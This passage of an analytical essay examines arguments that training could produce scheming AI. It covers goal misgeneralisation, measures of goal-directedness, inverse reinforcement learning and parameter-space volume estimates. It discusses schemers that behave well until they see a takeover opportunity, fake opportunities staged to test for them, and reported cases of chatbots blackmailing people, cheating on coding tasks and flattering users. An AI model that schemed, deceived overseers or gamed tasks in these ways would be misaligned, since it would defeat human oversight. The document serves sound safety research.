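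Sorting networks into classes needs as much care as the numbers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts decades ago to teach apes sign language, and warns against relying on an informal sense of knowing it when one sees it. Some researchers believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences. A sceptic asked whether the animals had simply learned that a frantic stream of signs for food or tickles got them the treat sooner. Someone who expects to find a schemer can misread a transcript in the same way.

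A real test of a goal-selection argument should therefore meet these conditions:

- The author publishes the sorting rule, the weights and the range of results that would refute the claim before the runs begin.
- Any fitted parameters come from other runs.
- Someone who doesn't know the prediction sorts the networks.
- At least one rival theory predicts a clearly different result, and there are enough runs to tell the two apart.

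The last condition is easy to neglect. If the theory that agents learn proxies and the theory that they learn the intended goals both predict high scores in training, then high training scores support neither theory.

### Are these arguments unfalsifiable?

Some critics think that arguments for AI catastrophe could never meet such a standard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences. The critics ask for a theory backed by evidence, not proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and they consider a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

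They illustrate the problem with a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The motive might be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, and one could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. Nobody reasons that way about colleagues. In terms of the odds formula, poisoners have a tiny prior weight, however many motives for poisoning one can list. We know this from long experience with people who bring food to work. We have no comparable record of AI systems capable of scheming, so the example shows that counting possible goals isn't enough, but it doesn't establish the weights for AI systems.

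Both sides of this dispute have also explained evidence after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of chatbots blackmailing people in experiments, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and say these look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviours are distinctly human and fit a theory of human drives better. Neither side had written down in advance which behaviours its proposed drives would produce, or how often, so we can't use these cases to choose between the two theories.

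Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders have a reasonable answer to part of the complaint. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* tells a parable about a Ponzi scheme whose spokesman guarantees that investors will get their money back in two years. When a sceptic says the scheme might collapse by then or might last longer, the spokesman calls this unfalsifiable and praises his own bold, clear prediction. The sceptic is still right, which shows that a vague forecast can be more accurate than a precise one and that being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. But the parable is persuasive partly because readers already know how Ponzi schemes end. The sceptic can draw on a well-understood mechanism and many past cases, and the critics say both are missing for AI.

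Carlsmith defends informal arguments on more modest grounds. Full scheming requires a model that understands its own situation, a real schemer would try not to get caught, and experiments that deliberately give a model bad goals don't show how often such goals arise on their own. Good evidence may therefore come late, and developers have to make decisions in the meantime. Carlsmith describes the hazy counting argument as a move towards "agnosticism rather than conviction" about what SGD prefers. The complaint doesn't defeat the argument on that reading, because someone who has no idea which class of model training favours shouldn't give schemers a probability near zero, and doesn't need an experiment to justify that.

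But ignorance can't justify a high probability either, and it limits how anyone can use new evidence. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything observed so far, those observations shouldn't change their odds. Someone who thinks schemers and honest models would look the same today can't cite bad behaviour as confirmation or be refuted by good behaviour. Anyone who has become more confident because of something chatbots did must think that behaviour was more likely under one hypothesis than the other. They could have said so in advance, and they should have become less confident if they had observed the opposite.

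Another response to the weakness of informal arguments is to look for proofs. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguments from misalignment didn't convince opponents, so a growing number of theorists offered theorems meant to show that artificial agents will seek power. A valid theorem removes doubts about the reasoning from premises to conclusion. It can't show that the premises describe the networks SGD produces, so its author still has to specify a training procedure, a measure and a result that would count against the claim.

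## Deciding what counts as the learned goal

Theories of training give weights to settings of the parameters, or to the functions from inputs to outputs that those settings compute. Goal-selection arguments are about goals. To connect the two, someone has to supply a rule that takes a trained network and returns a label such as "goes to the coin". Call the rule g. If p(θ) is the probability density for training to end at the parameters θ, then

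P(goal G) = ∫ p(θ) dθ, taken over all θ with g(θ) = G

A rule for deciding which goal a network has gives many different networks the same label, and may give some no label. Two people who agree about p can still disagree about the probability of a proxy goal if they use different rules. A rule can rely on what the agent does when goals conflict, on how well a utility function predicts its actions, or on what happens inside the network.

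### Labels from conflict tests

A conflict test is a situation, absent or rare in training, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions. Moving the coin away from the right-hand edge creates one. The test needs a baseline because an agent that only goes right will sometimes run into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, compared the standard agent with one that switched randomly between three rightward moves. The standard agent did only 3.63% better, which could be because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

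The label can also depend on which conflict the tester picks. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned a colour rather than a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green. A tester who used only red lines would therefore report that these agents pursue yellow things, while one who used green lines would report that many of them pursue lines.

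This seems to happen because the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. Agents that learned to find the yellow line through the red grid choose the yellow gem over a green line, while agents that learned through the green grid tend to choose the green line. Neither "yellow" nor "lines" describes these goals well. The colour grids don't fully explain the agents' choices, because in a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line explained only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems.

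Running more tests makes the label less arbitrary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to fetch coloured shapes, then let each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, with 100 attempts per pair. They checked whether a single score per object could account for an agent's choices:

P(chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

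Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent. On this approach the learned goal is a list of 24 numbers, which a theory of training could try to predict, though it covers only these objects in these mazes. (A gridworld study discussed later uses yet another behavioural label, the distance between an agent's policy and the best policy for each goal.)

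### Labels from utility functions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a utility function U improves predictions of an agent's actions over random guessing.

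To calculate it, one needs a model of how an agent with that utility function would behave at each level of competence. The model policy, π_β, is as random as it can be while achieving a given average utility. For a single decision, it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real agent best:

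MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, s is what it observes, d is the action it takes, and n is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best value of β is log 2, at which the model policy also walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. This policy gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, so the sign of β is needed to tell the two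 mice apart.

One could use MEG to decide which goal an agent has learned by computing it for the intended goal and the proxy, then choosing the goal with the higher score. The result would depend heavily on the test levels. For example, suppose a second mouse always walks right and ignores the cheese. If the cheese is always on the right, this mouse scores 0.69 for both "get the cheese" and "go right". If the cheese is on the left half the time, the mouse's score for cheese drops to zero. If the cheese is on the left in only a tenth of the levels, the mouse scores 0.37 for cheese, nearly twice as much as the mouse that follows the smell 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that MEG depends on the situations in which one observes the agent.

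What counts as the learned goal also depends on which variables the utility function can include. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so "Measuring Goal-Directedness" warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. The utility function that best predicts an agent also may not be the one its policy was optimal for. In a small gridworld, the paper widened the target from one square to as many as four and measured the MEG of the optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell because more policies now did well on it by accident. A search over other utility functions still found a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behavior better.

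### Labels from mechanisms

Looking inside a network might distinguish between goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, which are grids of internal activity, that appear to track the position of the cheese in a maze. The researchers could send the agent to a chosen square by editing these channels. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, a normalised measure of how likely the agent was to take the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

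This is good evidence that the agent's pursuit of cheese is more than a summary of its past choices. It supports predictions about untried mazes, provided the same channels still control the agent there. But the account is incomplete even for a maze-solver. A mechanistic label also needs a criterion for which mechanisms count as goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss an attempt to train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. The classifiers learned from networks trained with sparse and with dense loss functions, on the assumption that sparse ones produce goal-directedness, so their classifications are reliable only if that assumption is correct.

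### Why behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that different reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as a reward for the coin and a reward for going right do in the coin game.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. Suppose that an agent chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula like the one for π_β. Its policy then determines its reward function except for two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping:

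R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, γ is the agent's discount on future reward, and Φ is any function of the state. The agent gets a bonus for entering some states and loses it on leaving, so the extra terms cancel over a whole route, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are. The second kind of change shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

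As long as the environment stays the same, the differences between the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour matter little, because they all rank policies identically. (A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, since it never shows how bad it thinks the other actions are.) The differences can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a lever always opened a door in training. The agent's behaviour is compatible with any reward for pulling the lever and flooding the room, because that never happened. In a building where the lever does flood the room, the agent's choice depends on that unknown reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects of actions change in even one state, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't say how likely it is.

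A theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some environments leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, because the paths available in them never differ in ways that would distinguish the possible rewards. Adding environments where the paths do differ in these ways narrows the possibilities. More variety also helped in the coin game in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

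Variety does not help if the agent might be irrational in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy, so that p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy, since one can always pick a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. They argue that a preference for simplicity does not exclude these contrived pairs, because they are among the simplest. Every sensible pair (p, R) also produces the same behaviour as (−p, −R), an agent that wants the opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. The reversed pair takes hardly any more code to describe.

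They were writing about human preferences, but their argument doesn't depend on anything specific to humans. They conclude that one has to add assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. Researchers who experiment with small agents routinely add such assumptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated an agent as competent if it reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, and assumed that it preferred the object it reached first. Nobody would seriously suggest that these agents were trying and failing to avoid the objects they reached, but ruling that out is still an assumption and should be part of the sorting rule.

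An agent's behaviour in new situations depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. The AI is then considered for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models agree on everything the AI has observed but recommend opposite treatments for these new patients. An observer who is certain that the AI wants the best average outcome still can't predict its choice without knowing which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which past behaviour rules out at least one decision. This condition is easier to satisfy when the new situation was already common in training.

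### What ambiguous training can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training itself. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs that its developers cannot check, but its argument depends on a lemma about goals in general.

They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, and that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. Then the method may output an agent that pursues Ũ in the new situation, with very bad results for U. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because the training environment is ambiguous,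 this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may output it.

They apply this to honesty by imagining an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training. Training may therefore produce an agent that predicts the engineer's answer, which would be wrong when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest.

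The assumptions are substantial. The agents must be perfectly optimal on all the training distributions, and the developers and the AI must describe the world with the same variables. The stronger result also requires that the AI's answers affect nothing except its score. Most important, the training method must be indifferent between the optimal agents. A method is formally indifferent between two agents if it might output either "for all the developers know". The abstract omits this condition and states that no training strategy based on behavioural feedback can produce an honest agent with certainty.

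The result therefore partly reflects the developers' ignorance, which a theory of inductive bias is supposed to reduce. If such a theory showed that SGD almost always produces U, the method would no longer be indifferent in practice, and the lemma would be no cause for alarm. The lemma holds whether training produces Ũ in 99% of runs or one in a billion. The two goals have the same fit in the odds formula, so only their prior weights can distinguish between them.

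### Whether there is an inner goal to find

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that a network has a goal and the difficulty lies in finding out what it is. The discussion so far may seem to presuppose this view. Belrose and Pope instead favour goal reductionism, on which a network learns many habits that different contexts set off, and talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described this as a fallback argument against people who would rescue the counting argument by applying the principle of indifference only to goals.

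They illustrate it with a hospital planning system. The system prompts a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. It has an explicit inner objective, yet "minimise lawsuits" predicts its behaviour poorly. With a huge N, it would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not propose blackmailing the hospital's administrators. The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will do. But the example relies on a crude classifier trained on old plans, and a system that could accurately predict the consequences of its plans might pursue its objective much more flexibly.

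Another example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If the dots are usually flies, natural selection favors both aims equally. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no perfectly precise inner aim that could be right or wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard raise similar doubts about the mouse, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add another clause to the description of its goal. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

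One can concede most of this and still test a theory. One can use a theory to predict whether the frog will snap at black pellets without deciding what the frog really wants. Brown and Young predicted most of their agents' held-out choices without looking inside the networks. Anyone can also check how well a formal model fits a system, once the tester has fixed the model and the set of situations.

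The dispute then shifts to which situations belong in the set. Belrose and Pope say that SGD only has to produce systems that behave well in all the scenarios they are likely to encounter. People who worry about schemers could accept that claim as stated, but they think one of those scenarios is a real opportunity to seize power, and that training will not contain it.

### When every available test gives the same answer

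If a schemer and an aligned model give identical outputs in every situation where developers can run them, no behavioural rule can put them in different classes, and their MEG is the same for every utility function. Correct predictions of those outputs also cannot favour a theory that gives schemers 1% of the weight over one that gives them 99%.

The two models still differ as functions if the schemer would ever act on its goal, because their outputs must then diverge on some input, perhaps convincing evidence that a takeover would succeed. A theory that covers whole functions can predict the probability of each output on that input, though nobody can safely check this. Confidence in the prediction would have to come from the theory's record on conflict tests that people can run. Those tests mostly involve agents that can't scheme, which is the weakness Byrnes saw in the evidence from the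 coin-collecting agent.

Developers could try to reproduce the decisive input in a test by staging a fake opportunity. This works if the model can't tell that the opportunity is fake. If it can, the two models will agree on this test, as they do on the others.

If the models would also behave identically in deployment because an opportunity to scheme never comes, whether one of them is a schemer makes no difference to what happens. The distinction could still matter later, because two networks that compute the same function with different parameters can respond differently to further training.

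The remaining option is to distinguish the two models by their internal mechanisms. A schemer has to work out somewhere in its computation that good performance serves its later goal, so a method that reliably detected this step could tell the models apart even when their outputs matched. The rule g would then have to refer to internal computations, and a theory of training would have to predict how much weight goes to networks that contain this one. But nobody has defined this computation in a way that applies to an arbitrary network, and even in the maze-solver, which had no reason to conceal anything, researchers found only some of the mechanisms for seeking cheese.

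## Measuring how much of parameter space a solution occupies

Once a rule sorts trained networks by goal, each class of networks needs a weight. The most literal way to repair a counting argument is to count parameter settings instead of goals. A class's weight is then the share of parameter space that its networks occupy, measured under the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters. This supplies the measure that Carlsmith left open. It also removes the need to choose a description language, because the architecture and the starting distribution determine each class's weight.

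### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. Many settings can give the same function. The prior probability of a function f is the chance that a random, untrained network computes it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] · p₀(θ) dθ

Here p₀ is the starting distribution, and the bracketed term is 1 where the network computes f and 0 elsewhere.

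A network with two parameters shows how this differs from counting functions. It takes an input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. Counting functions gives each a weight of 1/4. But if w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, each constant function takes up 3/8 of parameter space and each of the other two takes up 1/8.

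If we add one training example, in which the input 0 should give the output 0, only "always 0" and "copy the input" fit it. Since both do, the odds between them are still the ratio of their volumes, 3 to 1. More generally, discarding every parameter setting that doesn't fit the data leaves a Bayesian posterior, in which each remaining function's probability is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all the remaining functions.

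The volume hypothesis is that such volumes largely determine which solution training finds. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions. In the strong form, training draws its final parameters from the Bayesian posterior, with a density proportional to p₀(θ) · e^(−L(θ)), where p₀ is the prior density and L is the total loss. Two parameter settings with the same prior density and the same loss are then equally likely. The basin form requires only that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region be proportional to that region's prior volume, so training may sample unevenly within the region. They think the strong form is probably false for real networks and find the basin form more realistic.

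### How common simple functions are

Hubinger's reply to the overfitting parody works only if many parameter settings implement the same simple function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

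They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. A function's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. If all functions were equally common, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats. On the curve they fitted, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation, since ten billion samples can't measure a frequency far below one in ten billion.

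The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out a function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low for strings that repeat earlier patterns. The results fitted a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound uses the coding trick that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, which gives probable things short descriptions. Given the network and its starting distribution, a function with probability p can be described in about log₂(1/p) bits.

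The bound is only an upper limit, so a function with a short description can still be rare. With a = 1 and b = 0, a 20-bit function can have a probability of at most about one in a million, and a 30-bit function at most about one in a billion. If the 30-bit function is at its limit and the 20-bit function has a probability of one in a trillion, the more complex function is a thousand times as common. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that functions drawn at random usually lie close to the limit, but random draws are likely to miss a simple function that is rare. Showing that a proxy goal is simpler than the intended goal therefore establishes only that the proxy's probability has a higher upper limit.

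Networks could also be more likely to compute complex functions because there are more of them, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this by changing how strongly a network favours simple functions. They used the same 128 inputs and a ten-layer network whose bias towards simple functions weakens when the starting parameters are more spread out. At a spread of 1, the probability of an individual function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but random networks mostly computed complex functions because there were so many more of them.

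Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias generalised much worse. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the bias and the generalisation changed with it. The function that the network with the stronger bias learned most often was typically simpler than the target function. If goals behave like these functions, then when the intended goal is complicated, training will often produce a simpler one that fits the same data.

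### Whether SGD follows volume

All of this concerns networks with randomly drawn parameters, but engineers find networks by training them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the main comparison of random sampling and training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They defined a function by the labels a network gave to 100 test images, so 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions fit the training data perfectly.

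They trained the network a million times from different random starts and counted how often SGD reached each function. To estimate the Bayesian posterior, they drew another million functions from the neural network Gaussian process, the model of very wide untrained networks that Belrose later recommended to Hubinger. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. In each case, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The average error rates were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling.

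The result is striking because nearly all of the 10^30 functions are useless. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the network's inductive bias and that SGD makes second-order differences, which depend on settings such as the batch size and the optimiser. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. This is excellent agreement for probabilities that span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but an error of that size would turn odds of 3 to 1 between two goals into either 30 to 1 or 3 to 10. Mingard and colleagues could also compare the probabilities only for functions that SGD found, so they could only conjecture that the agreement extends to the bad functions it never reached.

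A more direct test is to guess parameters at random until a setting fits the training data, then see how well it generalises. Chiang and colleagues, who introduced the name "volume hypothesis" in 2022, found that guessed networks did about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guessed networks did worse, and attributed the earlier result to problems with initialisation and the normalisation of the loss. Guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes for much larger data sets. They found that in many cases, most of the low-loss volume consisted of networks that did about as well on test data as those trained with well-tuned SGD, or better.

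Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the data set explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so a network with 75,958 weights has 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through these settings and keeps a running estimate of how many have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts moves towards rare combinations more readily than moves towards common ones. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is. The results for their base network on MNIST were as follows.

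| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random network that fits the data | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Random network's errors per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |

The gap in accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 13.5, and most of the other networks and data sets showed a similar trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the earlier experiments, but the last column makes the conclusion less secure. Any gap in accuracy must shrink as both methods approach 100%, and here random sampling made relatively more errors as the data grew, although on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In every case, a gap of at least five points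 remained at 600 images, so nobody has yet shown with this method that the gap closes.

Theoretical results are mixed too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed matrix factorisation, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several matrices together. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random setting chosen without looking at the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well in such cases, so its success there provably depends on more than volume. They also proved that, with a suitable normalisation, guess and check improves as layers are added until it is perfect. Matrix factorisation is much simpler than a real network, but the proofs rule out any general claim that volume alone explains generalisation.

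### Large volume and good behaviour

Large volume does not guarantee good behaviour. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of the same data set and measured the volume each solution occupies under the loss on the smallest fraction. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits a subset of 600, and generalises far better than a network trained only on that subset. But it occupies a much smaller volume, which may be why training on the subset never finds it.

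Adding data shrinks the volume of almost every solution, and it shrinks poorly generalising solutions faster. This suggests how conflict tests might work when designers add them to training. Networks that go to the coin may fit the original levels but occupy too little of parameter space for SGD to find them. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere would then increase the relative volume of these networks by shrinking the volume of networks that go right.

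Fan and colleagues also found exceptions in modular arithmetic and in a task of separating two spirals of points, where training sometimes found solutions that were smaller than the better ones it missed. There may have been many small solutions of the kind it found, with a large total volume. If so, measuring one network that pursues each goal isn't enough, because the odds depend on the total volume of all the networks that pursue it.

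### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Guessing does not work for networks of realistic size, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure the region around it. (Belrose is the critic of counting arguments discussed earlier.) Their method has five steps.

1. Take the trained network as the anchor.
2. Set a behavioural threshold. A nearby network counts as similar if its predicted probabilities differ from the anchor's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over a set of inputs. This is stricter than requiring low loss, since a similar network has to make nearly the same mistakes.
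3. Pick a random direction u in parameter space and find how far one can move along it before the behaviour crosses the threshold. This distance is the radius, r(u).
4. Repeat for many directions and convert the radii into a volume. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume is a known constant times the average of r(u)^n. Scherlis and Belrose weight the region by the starting distribution instead, because some parameters have no effect on the behaviour and would make the ordinary volume infinite.
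5. Precondition the sampling, which means choosing flat directions more often and then correcting for having done so.

The last step is necessary because of the exponent n. In the smallest network Scherlis and Belrose tested, with 4,810 parameters, a direction with a radius 1% longer than another's contributes about 6 × 10^20 times as much to the average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the longest radius in the sample, and random directions nearly always miss the long, thin parts of the region. To guess which directions are flat, they use the record of gradient sizes that the optimiser Adam keeps for each parameter.

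The chance that the estimate overstates the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Larger estimates are therefore more accurate, which makes preconditioners easy to compare. But the method can understate the volume by an unknown amount, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. The method also covers only points reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the threshold.

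They used it to compare a normal image classifier of 3.4 million parameters with a "poisoned" one, trained to generalise badly. The poisoned network had a smaller volume at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its volume was larger for much of the run and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its errors on new images diverged. Volume tends to fall as a network learns more, so comparing two networks' volumes means little unless their training losses are similar.

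The difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured the volumes using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Volume can therefore differ between networks that give the same answers on every available test, and they hope such measurements will eventually help detect scheming. The experiment supports that hope only weakly, because the poisoned network had to store a special pattern of failures, which presumably made it more complex. The simplicity argument predicts that a schemer could instead be simpler than a non-scheming network.

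### The precision that a comparison of goals needs

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network this similar to the trained one at random is about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

That is a one followed by 360 million zeros. They compare it to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

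The volume hypothesis is compatible with such a tiny volume, because any other specific network of this kind would also have a minuscule volume, and only the ratio between them matters. But that ratio is hard to measure precisely. An error of 0.01% in the exponent changes the volume by 36,000 orders of magnitude, while the factor of 2^50 from Carlsmith's fifty parameters is only about 15 orders of magnitude. To detect that factor by subtracting one exponent from another, both would have to be accurate to about one part in 24 million.

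The threshold matters even more than this. In Pythia, the volume varied roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, so making the threshold ten times stricter shrinks the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. (Singular learning theory's local learning coefficient measures how fast volume shrinks in this way, using the loss in place of KL divergence.) Using the same threshold for two networks cancels much of this effect. The estimator's shortfall cancels only if it is the same for both networks, and a preconditioner may suit one better than the other, so a higher lower bound for one goal doesn't prove that its true volume is larger.

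Researchers who want to compare goals should therefore estimate the ratio directly. They can, for example, take a random walk through the parameter settings that fit the training data, sampling them in proportion to their prior weight, and record how often the walk is in each class. If it spends 80% of its time among networks that go right and 20% among networks that go to the coin, the odds are 4 to 1, and neither absolute volume is needed. This works only if the walk crosses between the classes often enough. Otherwise, researchers would have to connect the two classes with a series of intermediate distributions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a related technique, thermodynamic integration, as a slower but potentially more accurate way to measure a single volume.

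Comparing volumes would also capture disadvantages of scheming that comparing goals alone leaves out. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's reasoning about when to play along and when to defect might take up extra parameters. Volume depends on the whole network, so it would reflect both this disadvantage and any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals.

### What a prediction about goals would look like

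Pakman and colleagues counted weight settings by training accuracy and test accuracy. Their method could be adapted to the coin-collecting agent by replacing training accuracy with the reward earned on the training levels, and test accuracy with the share of conflict levels in which the agent goes right. This would estimate, before any training, how much of the high-reward volume belongs to each kind of agent. The volume hypothesis would then predict the share of seeds that produce each kind. The agent would have to be small, because Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours for a network of about 150,000 binary weights.

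If the share of seeds is wrong, an equation from Scherlis and Belrose shows how much of the result volume leaves unexplained. For two classes A and B,

log odds of A against B = log(volume of A ÷ volume of B) + log(density in A ÷ density in B)

Density here is the average rate at which training reaches points in a class, relative to the starting distribution. The equation is true by definition, so no experiment can refute it by itself. The strong volume hypothesis adds that the density ratio is 1 for classes with the same loss. A weaker version claims only that volume contributes more to the log odds than density does. A researcher has to commit to one of these claims, or to some other value for the density ratio, before seeing the trained agents.

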